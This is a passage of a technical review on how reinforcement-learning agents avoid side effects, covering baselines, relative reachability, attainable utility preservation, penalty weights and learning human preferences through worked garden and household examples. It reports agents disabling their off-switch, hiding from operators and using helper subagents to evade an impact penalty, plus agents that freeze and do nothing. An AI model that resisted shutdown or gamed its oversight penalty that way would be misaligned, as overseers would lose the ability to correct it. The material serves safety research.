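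With the inaction baseline, the result depends on how the designer defines inaction. If it means that the controller had taken the no-op since autumn, the house would have frozen long ago, and keeping it warm would count as a large deviation. If it means that nobody had installed the controller, the old thermostat would have kept the house warm, so keeping it warm would not count as a large deviation. The designer could also define the no-op as leaving the last setting in place, but this could leave a heater at full power all night, which is dangerous.

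*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* argues that a baseline represents what happens by default and does not need to be safe. If something bad would have happened without the agent, it is not the agent's side effect. This is reasonable for a fence that blows down in a storm. It is less convincing when a family has replaced its thermostat with the agent, since the house would freeze without the agent only because the family relied on it.

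### A known safe policy as the baseline

Amodei and colleagues suggest replacing the no-op with a policy that is known to be safe but not the best at the task, and then looking for improvements on it. Under such a policy, the heating might hold the house at 18 °C, and the robot on the steps might lower the pot gently onto the nearest flat surface. The baseline would then include a warm house and an undamaged pot.

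*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures harm relative to a reference action, which the designer can fix in advance or take from a baseline policy. The agent's reward is the outcome of its action minus a weight times the harm rate. One of the paper's examples is surgery, which can leave patients with early-stage disease worse off than a less invasive treatment would.

Writing a safe policy takes expert knowledge and time, and according to *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers*, it is not always feasible. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better baseline for the car, but they see no easy way to define such policies independently of the task. A home with a heater, a sprinkler and a robot would need at least three safe policies, and a heater baseline of 18 °C might be too cold for a house with a newborn baby.

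The penalty also treats whatever the safe policy does as acceptable. If the safe route to the bin crosses the lawn, the robot receives no penalty for leaving wheel tracks on it. Improvements on the safe policy count as deviations too. A controller that let the empty house cool to 15 °C during the day would save energy but be penalised for the temperature difference. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* calls the design of safe baselines for continuous control an open problem, and argues that researchers must solve it before using impact penalties for such tasks, which would include heating and ventilation.

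## Measuring change by the options it removes

A deviation measure that only counts differences from the baseline treats crushing the seedlings the same as brushing leaves off the back step, since each changes one thing. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP) instead measure how a change affects what the agent can still reach or achieve.

### Why distance and influence mislead

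The distance between two states does not show whether the change can be reversed. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* makes this objection with the example of a box that an agent can either move or wedge irreversibly in a corner. Similarly, the distance is the same whether a robot pushes a flowerpot one meter across a patio or one meter off a wall, though the fall could break it. The designer could give broken pots a larger weight, but would then need a list of everything that can break.

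Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing the agent's influence instead of the changes it makes. People might prefer that a cleaning robot not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it never uses the water there. A common measure of influence is empowerment, the largest possible mutual information between an agent's future actions and its future state. Mutual information is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment over a given number of steps is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent could bring about. A robot locked in a shed has 2 bits of empowerment if it can bring about 4 states, and 6 bits if a key lets it bring about 64.

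Amodei and colleagues point out that empowerment measures precision of control rather than the size of the consequences. A button that can cut the power to a million houses adds only one bit, because the agent either presses it or doesn't. In a smart home, the valve on the water main would also add one bit, while a lamp with 16 brightness levels would add four. Conversely, an agent has maximum empowerment if someone nearby writes down everything it does, because every sequence of actions then produces a different record. A smart home that logs every command would have the same effect.

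Penalizing empowerment can even encourage damage. Amodei and colleagues give the example of an agent that destroys a vase so that it no longer has the option of breaking it later. Similarly, while the seedlings are intact, the recycling robot can either leave their bed intact or crush it. Crushing the bed removes that choice, which lowers the robot's empowerment by up to one bit and reduces the penalty at every later step.

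Rewarding empowerment would discourage irreversible damage, but Krakovna and colleagues expect it to cause interference, since an agent keeps more options open by stopping other people from using things up. They also consider penalizing only a fall in empowerment below the baseline. This would miss cases where the agent loses access to some states but gains access to others. For example, a robot that crushed the seedlings but gained access to a greenhouse could have as much empowerment as before. To detect the loss, a measure has to record which states the agent can reach as well as how many.

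### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[ γᵣᴺ ]

Here N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, the maximum is over all policies, and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γᵣ = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γᵣ = 1, reachability is the highest probability of ever reaching y from x.

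The simplest penalty based on this is unreachability, 1 − R(sₜ; bₜ), where sₜ is the present state and bₜ is the baseline. Its weakness is that any irreversible change can bring it to its maximum of 1. Once the agent has broken one vase, breaking another 99 adds nothing. Relative reachability avoids this by averaging the losses over all states:

d(sₜ, bₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max( R(bₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0 )

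|S| is the number of states, and the maximum with 0 means that only losses count.

For the recycling robot, a state consists of the robot's position, whether the recycling is in the bin, and whether the seedlings are intact or crushed. The seedlings are intact in half of the states. Before the robot crosses the bed, every state is reachable, provided the robot can take the recycling back out of the bin. Afterwards, it can never reach a state with intact seedlings. With γᵣ = 1, reachability falls from 1 to 0 for half of the states and stays the same for the rest, so the deviation is 0.5. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for one step, this deviation counts only once. The return for crossing the bed becomes 6 − 0.5λ, while the return for taking the path remains 4, so the robot takes the path if λ is greater than 4.

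The figure is 0.5 regardless of how much anyone cares about the seedlings, because permanently fixing a feature that has two possible values makes half of the states unreachable. Later losses also count for less. If a room holds ten vases, breaking the first adds 0.5 to the deviation, breaking the second adds 0.25, and breaking the tenth adds about 0.001. The deviation is larger for ten broken vases than for one, but an agent that has already broken several has little reason to spare the next.

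Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people value access to some states much more than others. They also note that discounted reachability accounts for the time it takes to reach a state but not for the reward lost on the way. If the recycling robot could order and plant new seedlings, an intact bed would remain reachable, so the undiscounted penalty for crushing the old ones would be zero, whatever the new ones cost.

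### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replace the reachability of states with the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, and the agent learns an action value Qᵢ for each of them. In the version that *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* uses, the agent's reward is

R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅) |

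Here R is the task reward, n is the number of auxiliary goals, and ∅ is the no-op. The original version divides the sum of the changes by the total of Qᵢ(s,∅), so the penalty doesn't depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards. The example below leaves out this scaling and any discounting.

Designers do not know the correct reward function, but Turner and colleagues argue that an agent that stays able to pursue many different goals probably also stays able to pursue the correct one. An agent that breaks a vase, for example, becomes less able to pursue every goal that involves the vase.

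Suppose the recycling robot has one auxiliary goal, harvesting vegetables from the bed, which is worth 10. Crushing the seedlings lowers the attainable value from 10 to 0, so the deviation is 10 and any λ above 0.2 keeps the robot on the path. If its only auxiliary goal were to stand by the gate, crushing the seedlings would produce a deviation of 0, and the robot would cross the bed whatever the value of λ. With both goals, the average deviation is 5, and λ must exceed 0.4 to keep the robot on the path.

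Under certain conditions, relative reachability is a special case of this approach, with one auxiliary goal for each state, a reward of 1 for reaching that state, and a penalty only for losses. AUP normally penalizes gains as well, even though nobody minds if an agent becomes better at the correct task. Turner and colleagues count gains because an agent might resist being switched off. An agent that hides from its operators can pursue more goals than it could if switched off, so hiding counts as a gain. In their off-switch test, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch. Krakovna and colleagues found the same for both measures with the inaction baseline, while agents also penalized for gains left the switch alone. They warn that penalizing gains can make it harder for an agent to bring about desirable changes.

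AUP penalizes easily reversible actions only lightly. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* proves that if an agent can get from each of two states to the other within k steps, the attainable value of any goal with a reward between 0 and 1 per step differs between the states by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of γ = 0.97, a change that takes ten steps to reverse can alter a goal's value by at most 8.8, compared with up to 33.3 for an irreversible change.

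### Rewards for future tasks

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. The agent therefore receives a bonus for remaining able to do possible future tasks:

r_aux(s) = β D(s) Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s), where Vᵢ(s) = E[ γ^Nᵢ(s) ]

Each future task i is to reach a particular state, F(i) is the task's probability, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps needed to reach that state from s. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. β has the same role as the penalty weight. In the paper, every state is equally likely to be the goal.

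If γ is very close to 1, the recycling robot gets nearly all of its bonus at the end, about β if the bed is intact and β/2 if it is crushed. Crossing the bed then returns about 6 + 0.5β and taking the path returns about 4 + β, so the robot prefers the path only if β exceeds 4, the same threshold as for relative reachability.

| Measure | Deviation or lost bonus from crushing the seedlings | Weight needed to protect them |
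|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, undiscounted | 0.5 | λ > 4 |
| AUP, harvest goal only | 10 | λ > 0.2 |
| AUP, harvest and gate goals | 5 | λ > 0.4 |
| AUP, gate goal only | 0 | No weight is enough |
| Future tasks, γ close to 1 | 0.5β | β > 4 |

To prevent interference, the paper adds a reference agent that starts from the baseline state. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both agents have reached the goal. In a deterministic environment, the value of each future task is then the smaller of the two agents' values, and the paper shows that this produces the same incentives as relative reachability.

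### Larger worlds

Krakovna and colleagues compute reachability between all pairs of states. They call this intractable for anything more complex than a grid world and suggest using a set of representative states instead. A garden with 400 possible robot positions and ten objects, each either intact or broken, has 400 × 2¹⁰ = 409,600 states and about 168 billion pairs.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* tested a similar shortcut. Its RL agents used a sample of 10 possible future tasks for each estimate, and some agents used a neural network to predict the value of each task. In one type of grid world, boxes stood between the agent and some coins. The agent could collect the coins faster by pushing boxes into places where it could never retrieve them.

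| Agent | Side effects per episode: 2 boxes | Side effects per episode: 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2 | 3 |
| Bonus for being able to return to the start | 2 | 3 |
| Future-task bonus, exact | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| Future-task bonus, neural network | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The bonus for being able to return to the starting state had no effect because the coins disappear once the agent collects them, which makes returning impossible. The neural network made the method feasible with three boxes, but the agent still caused about a third of the damage.

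AUP needs only one set of action values per auxiliary goal, so Turner and colleagues expected it to scale better. In their grid worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* then tested the method in SafeLife. Its worlds have billions of states, and the researchers used a single auxiliary goal that nobody had designed. Training had four stages:

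1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps and recorded images of the world.
2. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them, learned to reduce each image to one number. That number became the auxiliary reward.
3. For a million steps, the agent learned action values for this auxiliary reward.
4. For 3.9 million steps, it trained on the task reward minus the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

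The researchers compared this agent with four others. Two were standard RL agents with no penalty, one using PPO and the other DQN. The third used AUP with an auxiliary reward computed from a random weighting of the image. The fourth was a PPO agent with a distance penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. As in the earlier SafeLife tests, the side effect score compared the green cells with those on an undisturbed board.

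| Task | Side effects with AUP, as a share of PPO's | Reward with AUP, compared with PPO's | Distance penalty, compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy | 28% | Higher | Similar side effects, less reward |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create patterns, with random new life | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar | Far fewer side effects, less reward |

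The distance penalty did better than its critics might expect in the three tasks where nothing changed at random, because counting changed cells came close to measuring the hidden side effect score. It failed in the task where new life appeared at random, which resembles a garden more than the other three do.

The AUP results varied with the levels. In a further experiment on the easy task, the agent with the default settings earned 98 percent of PPO's reward but caused just over half of PPO's side effects, compared with 28 percent in the first comparison. Side effects also tended to increase with the number of training levels. In the main comparison, the researchers tested the agents on the same eight levels they had trained on, so the results do not show how the agents would behave on new levels. The further experiment included a condition with a new level in every episode, in which even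 the worst AUP setting caused fewer side effects than PPO.

Surprisingly, even one arbitrary goal worked. The researchers suspect that destroying patterns makes a wide range of goals harder to achieve, so almost any goal can be used to detect the damage. But they could not explain why four or eight goals gave worse results than one, and the goal based on random weighting helped substantially only in the task with random new life. In a real garden, damage to seedlings might have as little effect on a goal derived from a camera image as on the goal of standing by the gate.

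SafeLife still seems to be the most demanding setting in which anyone has tested these penalties. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports AUP results from small grid worlds and worlds based on the Game of Life. No test of relative reachability, AUP or the future-task bonus in a realistic simulator of homes, gardens or robots appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026.

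### Setting the penalty weight

In the examples above, the weight λ needed to protect the seedlings ranges from just over 0.2 to just over 4, although the seedlings and the task are the same. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* explains that λ generally has to convert the deviation measure's units into units of reward as well as express how much impact matters.

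In most of Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, the scaling in the original AUP formula means that an agent with λ above 1 never finishes its task. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, which ends the episode. It can then no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, so the values of those goals all fall to zero and the scaled deviation is exactly 1. Reaching the goal therefore brings a net reward of 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

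Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent behaves as they want. Turner and colleagues thought this would reduce the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough. But *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* warns that the range of useful weights can be very small, so a single reduction may take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm.

For the recycling robot, this range can disappear. The calculation for relative reachability was based on a robot that could take the recycling back out of the bin. If it can't, delivery also makes half of the states unreachable. A robot that takes the path then has a deviation of 0.5. One that crosses the bed has a deviation of 0.5 for the seedlings and 0.25 for the delivery, which removes half of the states it could still reach. Its total is 0.75, only 0.25 more than for the path.

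| Choice | Return | λ = 4 | λ = 8 | λ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the seedlings | 6 − 0.75λ | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Take the path | 4 − 0.5λ | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot crushes the seedlings if the weight is below 8 and stays in the kitchen if it is above 8, assuming that standing still carries no penalty. No weight makes the path the best choice. The designer could ignore states in which the recycling has come back out of the bin, but would then have to specify which irreversible changes belong to the task.

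*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* chose the highest weight β at which the agent still completed its task or, when it used a neural network, still earned at least 90 percent of the reward. This method needs no measure of side effects. However, for the robot that cannot undo its delivery, the highest weight at which it still delivers is just under 8, and at that weight it crosses the bed.

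In SafeLife, Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* trained RL agents with a range of penalty weights on three tasks. The article does not specify the deviation measure, so the results concern penalty weights in general and are not direct evidence about AUP. For the task of creating patterns amid random new life, it combined performance and safety in one score:

score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

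Length is the number of steps in the episode. An agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps scores 0. Every trained agent scored below 0, whatever its penalty weight. Some earned a moderately high reward and others caused few side effects, but none managed both.

This is consistent with the finding that AUP removed 61 percent of PPO's side effects on the same type of task. The score depends heavily on the weight given to side effects. If reward and side effects both run from 0 to 1, an agent that earned the full reward in 500 steps would score 87.5 before the deduction and fall below 0 once its side effects exceeded about 0.44. An agent could therefore cause far fewer side effects than PPO and still score lower than one that never moved.

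When agents had to remove patterns, small weights made little difference to either reward or safety. Above a weight of about 0.35, reward fell quickly, and side effects soon dropped to near zero because the agents stopped doing the task. No weight gave a good compromise between performance and safety. In the navigation task, larger weights reduced side effects, but the agents did not learn at any weight to go through the robust yellow patterns instead of the fragile green ones. Weights & Biases concludes that a very abrupt trade-off calls for new techniques rather than a better choice of weight.

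*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* found a similar limit. With a final λ of 0.5, the agent was more cautious than with the usual 0.1, and with larger values it stopped moving. The researchers increased λ gradually because an agent that faces a large penalty too early has no time to adapt and does nothing.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* points out that an agent that predicts its effects in great detail will find more of them, and so has more reason to do nothing. Outdoors, these effects can be as small as scattered leaves. Predicting in less detail would not help, since the agent also needs good predictions to avoid real damage.

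*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP but adjusts λ during operation instead of fixing it, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. It also allows scoring functions other than action values. Adjusting λ could spare designers from guessing it in advance, but a household system would still need some way to recognize a violation, and crushed seedlings may go unnoticed for days.

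### Good changes and bad changes

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* illustrates a further objection with an RL system that runs a chemical plant. The system earns reward for production and loses reward for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two reactions produce the same output, but one releases 50 kilograms of oxygen and the other releases 5 kilograms of toxic gas. The system will prefer the toxic reaction at any positive penalty weight λ. Raising λ strengthens this preference until the plant shuts down.

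The plant's penalty is based on mass, but penalties based on options can have the same problem. Undiscounted relative reachability penalizes a robot as much for pulling out a weed as for crushing the seedlings. It gives no penalty for opening a gate that had rusted shut, because it counts only losses. AUP, however, can penalize opening the gate, because this makes any goal on the other side easier to pursue.

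The designer can respond by choosing the auxiliary goals. An agent that cares for the bed could have the harvest as an auxiliary goal but no goal that requires weeds. Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent on several useful tasks, such as handling vases and cleaning, and then using these as auxiliary goals for a more ambitious task. The agent would then be penalized for disturbing anything relevant to the earlier tasks, without the designer having to list side effects. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* accepts that AUP can account for human values in this way but considers the choice of goals an open problem, because the designer could again leave something out.

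*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* offers a second response, which is to penalize only changes for the worse. Its penalty averages the negative changes across several sets of action values, so an action that improves all of them receives no penalty. This works for the rusted gate, but penalizing only losses also allowed agents to disable their off-switches.

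Krakovna, one of the main developers of impact measures, conceded in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that such a measure probably cannot be both useful and independent of what people value. A measure that depends on human values can still be worthwhile, because it only has to be easier to specify than everything people want. A short list of household tasks is probably easier to write than a list of every possible kind of damage.

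### Other people and other machines

Relative reachability, AUP and the future-task bonus all measure the agent's own options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes this about AUP and future tasks and develops a method that applies to harm to someone else. Suppose a robot in a shared home leaves a heavy planter in front of a wheelchair ramp. The robot may be able to move the planter again in a few steps, in which case its own options hardly change and the penalty under undiscounted reachability would be zero. Meanwhile, a resident in a wheelchair may be unable to leave the house.

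The recycling robot might ask a robotic mower to clear a route through the bed instead of crushing the seedlings itself. A measure that includes the state of the bed would still count this loss if the robot's model predicts what the mower will do, because the penalty depends on the consequences of the robot's request, whichever machine carries it out.

A more powerful helper could defeat the measure. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, a post from 2020, considers an agent whose single auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button. Without a helper, the value of this goal depends on how far the agent is from the button. *Appendix*, a companion post on how a helper could become powerful, argues that such a helper would have many ways to hold the agent's expected auxiliary reward constant and so keep the penalty very low. For example, a robot whose only auxiliary goal was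 to stand on the doormat could hand its work to a helper that controlled the whole house. By opening and closing doors, the helper could keep the doormat exactly as easy to reach as if the robot had done nothing, then rearrange everything else without adding to the robot's penalty.

More auxiliary goals would make this harder, because the second system would have to preserve the robot's ability to achieve each of them. If one goal were to harvest the vegetables, the system would have to keep the bed intact or give the robot another way to get the same reward. It is unclear how much these requirements would restrain a very capable system.

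Another reply is to use the agent's own task as the only auxiliary goal. If a second system increased the task reward the agent could obtain, it would also increase the agent's measured ability, and therefore the penalty. If the system instead held that ability constant whatever the agent did, every action would be worth the same for the task as doing nothing, so the agent would gain nothing. But the recycling robot's task reward doesn't depend on the seedlings, so a penalty based only on that reward would not protect them.

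## Learning which changes people mind

A value-neutral penalty can be the same for pulling out a weed as for crushing a seedling. To tell the two apart, an agent needs evidence of what people want. Researchers have looked for this evidence in the state in which people left their homes, in their answers to questions, and in how an agent's actions affect other people's plans.

### Evidence in the arrangement of a home

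Shah and colleagues turned their idea that an arranged home reveals its occupants' preferences into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. The robot observes the home once, on arrival. The algorithm then simulates how the occupant, Alice, might have behaved under different reward functions, and looks for the one that makes the observed state s₀ most likely:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

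Here θ is the set of weights that Alice gives to features such as the number of broken vases, and the sum covers every history τ that ends in s₀. The algorithm assumes that Alice nearly always takes the better action when it is much better, but chooses almost at random when the actions are about equally good. The robot then plans with a weighted sum of the inferred reward and the reward its designer specified.

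In a simplified example, Alice has walked to the bin five times and the bed of seedlings is still intact. If she minds about the seedlings, she always takes the path, so the bed is intact with probability 1. If she doesn't, she crosses the bed half of the time, and the probability that it is intact after five trips is 1/32. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, the chance that Alice minds is now 32/33, or about 97 percent.

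Shah and colleagues compared the algorithm with other methods in their grid worlds, again using robots that planned with a complete model.

| Test | Specified reward only | Penalty for deviating from the starting state | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the room | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Toy train on a track | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
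| Picking apples without instructions | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Supplying the train with a battery without instructions | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Failed | Passed | Passed | Failed |

In the train test, the robot with the deviation penalty immediately broke the train to stop it from moving. The robot that inferred preferences kept the train running. It inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, because either preference could explain a missing battery. The same robot also saw two apples in a basket and continued picking.

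In the last test, Alice would never have gone near the vase, so finding it intact was no evidence of whether she cared about it, and the robot broke it. Similarly, if Alice always left by the front door, the seedlings would be intact whether or not she cared about them, and the estimate would stay at 50 percent. The robot avoided the vase when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered histories in which she would have passed the vase.

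The algorithm needs hand-written features and a model of how the home changes on its own. Without that model, the robot might infer from a weedy garden bed that somebody wanted weeds. It also needs an estimate of how long Alice has been acting in the home. If the estimate is too short, the robot learns little. If it is too long, the robot still tends to learn what to avoid but gets worse at inferring tasks, because picking only two apples in 100 steps suggests that Alice didn't want apples much. The robot also can't learn from seedlings if it arrives in February, when the bed is bare.

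### Asking before altering

A robot can also ask a person what it is allowed to change. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a method that Zhang, Durfee and Singh published in 2018. The agent starts with a list of features and knows which ones it might not be allowed to change. It first looks for a policy that leaves all of these uncertain features unchanged. If it finds one, it follows that policy without asking. Otherwise, it asks a person about a few features, chosen to minimize regret, and plans again.

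For example, a recycling robot that is unsure about the seedlings and a wheelbarrow can take the path without asking. If the wheelbarrow blocks the path, the robot has to ask whether it may move the wheelbarrow or cross the bed. This takes far less of the owner's time than asking about every object in the garden.

The robot can only ask about features on its list. Outdoors, it may find that every route changes something, such as the grass under its wheels. In a 2020 version of the method, the agent stops working if it finds side effects are unavoidable. Saisubramanian and colleagues object that this doesn't suit an agent that should finish its task with as little harm as possible.

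### Counting other people's plans

Penalties based on the agent's own options can miss a planter left in front of a wheelchair ramp. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead give the agent a share of the return that others can expect after it finishes. At each step the agent receives its task reward multiplied by α₁. At the last step it also receives

γ α₂ Σ P(V) V(s′)

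Here s′ is the state in which the agent leaves the world. Each V is a value function, which gives the return someone could expect from that state, and P(V) is the probability that V is correct. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weight the agent's own reward and other people's returns, respectively.

Suppose a neighbor grows the seedlings for a harvest worth 10. With α₁ = 1 and no discounting, crossing the bed returns 6 and taking the path returns 4 + 10α₂, so the robot takes the path if α₂ is above 0.2.

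In one example, three agents are walking to an exit, and each loses 1 point per step. The second agent has a garden on the shortest route and loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. When the first agent gave the second agent's losses no weight, it crossed the garden. With a weight of 1, it went around. With a weight of 10, it went around and also gave up 50 points to build a fence, because the third agent's walk through the garden would have counted as a loss of 200. The third agent then had to take the longer route.

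Alamdari and colleagues trained an RL agent in a grid world where two agents needed the same key to enter a factory. When the first agent had no concern for the second, it left with the key. Returning the key lowered its own result by 1 point and improved the second agent's from −123 to −33, so a caring coefficient (the weight given to the second agent's result) just above 1/90 was enough to make it return the key. With a coefficient above 1, the first agent let the second use the key first, which lowered its own result by another 8 points and raised the second agent's by another 8.

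This agent has a reason to help people as well as avoid harming them. To limit it to avoiding harm, a designer can replace V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), so that the agent gets no reward for improving on the starting state. In one example, agents take turns playing with a doll. An agent with the original reward moved the doll closer to most of the others, while one with the modified reward left it alone because moving it would have put it farther from one of them.

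The method requires a probability distribution over other people's value functions. Alamdari and colleagues suggest that a designer could build one through observation of the surroundings, simulation or crowdsourcing, but did not try this. They acknowledge that people's rewards may be on different scales, which makes the coefficients hard to set. For the sum, they assume that the agent finishes before anyone else acts, which they consider a reasonable approximation for a household robot that works while the residents are out.

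*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) has the agent estimate other people's rewards from some of its own kinds of reward, so it does not need to know theirs. This works only as far as their rewards overlap. The recycling robot earns reward only for emptying its load quickly, so if it applied that reward to the neighbor, it would still assign no value to the seedlings.

### A learned penalty and a limit on lost reward

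Saisubramanian and colleagues assume that the agent knows nothing about side effects when it starts work. Their method has three steps:

1. The agent collects feedback about side effects, either from a person or by exploring.
2. It trains a model on this feedback to predict the penalty for actions that the feedback did not cover. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.
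3. It plans again, choosing the policy with the lowest expected penalty among those whose task value is within δ of the best:

minimize the expected penalty, subject to V^π(s₀) ≥ V*(s₀) − δ

V* is the best possible task value from the starting state s₀, V^π is the task value of policy π, and δ is the slack. The recycling robot's best return is 6. With δ = 2, it may accept any return of at least 4, so it takes the path. With δ = 1, it needs a return of at least 5, so it crosses the bed however large the learned penalty is.

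The slack has the same units as the task reward, so nobody has to decide how many minutes a crushed seedling is worth. It can also work where a penalty weight fails, as with the robot that could not take the recycling back out of the bin. No weight on relative reachability made the path that robot's best choice. With δ = 2, the path is the best choice because it does less damage than crossing the bed, and staying in the kitchen earns too little reward to be allowed.

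Once the agent knows which actions cause harm, it can calculate the smallest slack that avoids all of them. It rules out every harmful action, plans again, and takes the difference between the task values of the original and new plans, which is 6 − 4 = 2 in this example. If the agent can't complete the task without a harmful action, a person has to choose the slack.

However, the agent will use all of its slack even for a tiny improvement. With δ = 2, the recycling robot takes the same detour to save one seedling as to save two hundred. The planning framework that Saisubramanian and colleagues build on applies the limit at each decision, allowing an action only if its task value is within (1 − γ)δ of the best action's. This keeps small losses from adding up to more than δ, but it is very strict when a single decision causes the whole loss. With γ = 0.95, turning onto the path reduces the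 robot's discounted return by about 2.4, so this rule would require a δ of nearly 50.

### How the type of feedback matters

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method in two simulated worlds, each with a 15 × 15 grid. In one, an agent pushed a box across a room and could dirty the floor covering, with a penalty of 5 or 10 depending on the surface. In the other, a car could drive through puddles quickly, at a cost of 1 per move, or slowly, at a cost of 2. Splashing had a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian was near and 5 otherwise. The agents planned with models of their tasks, and an oracle that knew the right answers replaced a person.

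| Feedback | What the person does | Result when side effects were avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | Gives the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions | Large reduction with 500 answers |
| Strict approval | Rejects every harmful action | Large reduction with 500 answers |
| Lenient approval | Rejects only severely harmful actions | The agent did not learn about mild harm |
| Corrections | Watches the agent, stops it and shows an acceptable action | Needed the fewest samples |
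| Demonstrations | Performs the whole task a few times | Better than no feedback, but unreliable even with more demonstrations |
| Exploration | Nothing, because a simulator supplies the penalties | The agent learned within a reasonable number of episodes |

The agent learned little from demonstrations because they contained no information about states the person never visited. The agent also explored only a small part of the grid, mostly near its usual route, but this was often the part that mattered for the task.

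In another test, the agent could not push the box to its goal without dirtying something. Strict approval did worse here because it doesn't distinguish a slightly dirty rug from a ruined one, and the agent needs that distinction to choose the lesser harm.

These results show how much the agent can learn from perfect answers, but not whether a household would provide them. At one answer a minute, 500 answers take more than eight hours. The agent needs fewer corrections than answers, but someone has to watch the robot the whole time to make them.

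### Choosing what to ask and how

Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, try to reduce this effort by choosing both the situations and the type of question. They call the method adaptive feedback selection. A longer version with a user study, *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026), describes it as a loop:

1. The agent groups states with similar features, such as grass with puddles and grass without.
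2. It picks states from every group, taking more from groups where earlier answers contradicted its predictions.
3. It chooses one type of question and puts it to the person for all of the selected states.
4. It retrains its model of side effects on the answers and updates the weights of the groups.

The size of the contradiction is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a prediction q is from the observed proportions p:

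D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

In the 2026 version, p and q are the proportions of a state's actions that cause no harm, mild harm and severe harm. Suppose the model predicts severe harm for one of four actions, the person reports it for two, and both label the rest harmless. The divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.25), or about 0.14. It would be 0 if the prediction had matched the person's report.

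This measure can miss wrong predictions because it compares proportions, not individual actions. If the model predicts that turning left will break the vase when turning right will, the proportions match and the divergence is 0. The agent then has no reason to ask more about that group of states.

To choose a type of question f, Anand and Saisubramanian give each type a score and use the one with the highest:

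score(f) = ψ(f) / (V_f × C(f)) + √( log t / (n_f + ε) )

ψ(f) is the probability that the person answers, C(f) is the effort of answering, t is the number of the current round, n_f is the number of earlier answers of this type, and ε is a tiny constant. They call V_f the information gain, but by their definition it is the divergence that remains after the model has learned from the answers. Dividing by it therefore favors questions from which the model learned well.

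The second term favors feedback types the agent has rarely used. Suppose that by round 10 the agent has received six approvals and one correction. Approvals are easy to give (ψ = 0.9, C = 1) but leave a divergence of 0.3, while corrections are harder (ψ = 0.5, C = 4) and leave 0.05. The first term is 3 for approval and 2.5 for correction. The second term adds about 0.6 for approval and 1.5 for correction, which brings the totals to about 3.6 and 4.0, so the agent asks for a correction.

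In simulation, adaptive selection caused no more side effects than the other querying methods, and sometimes fewer. Combining two types of question generally helped, but the best order varied. Agents did better with demonstrations before corrections in a box-pushing world, but after them in a world with vases. An agent that stopped asking once the divergence fell below a threshold used fewer queries than the fixed budget of 400 and performed about as well.

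Anand and Saisubramanian report that adaptive selection did not substantially affect task performance, but some of their figures suggest otherwise. In the vase world, the average cost of the task rose from 36 without learning to 63, an increase of 75 percent. The average cost for an agent with full knowledge of the side effects was only about 54.

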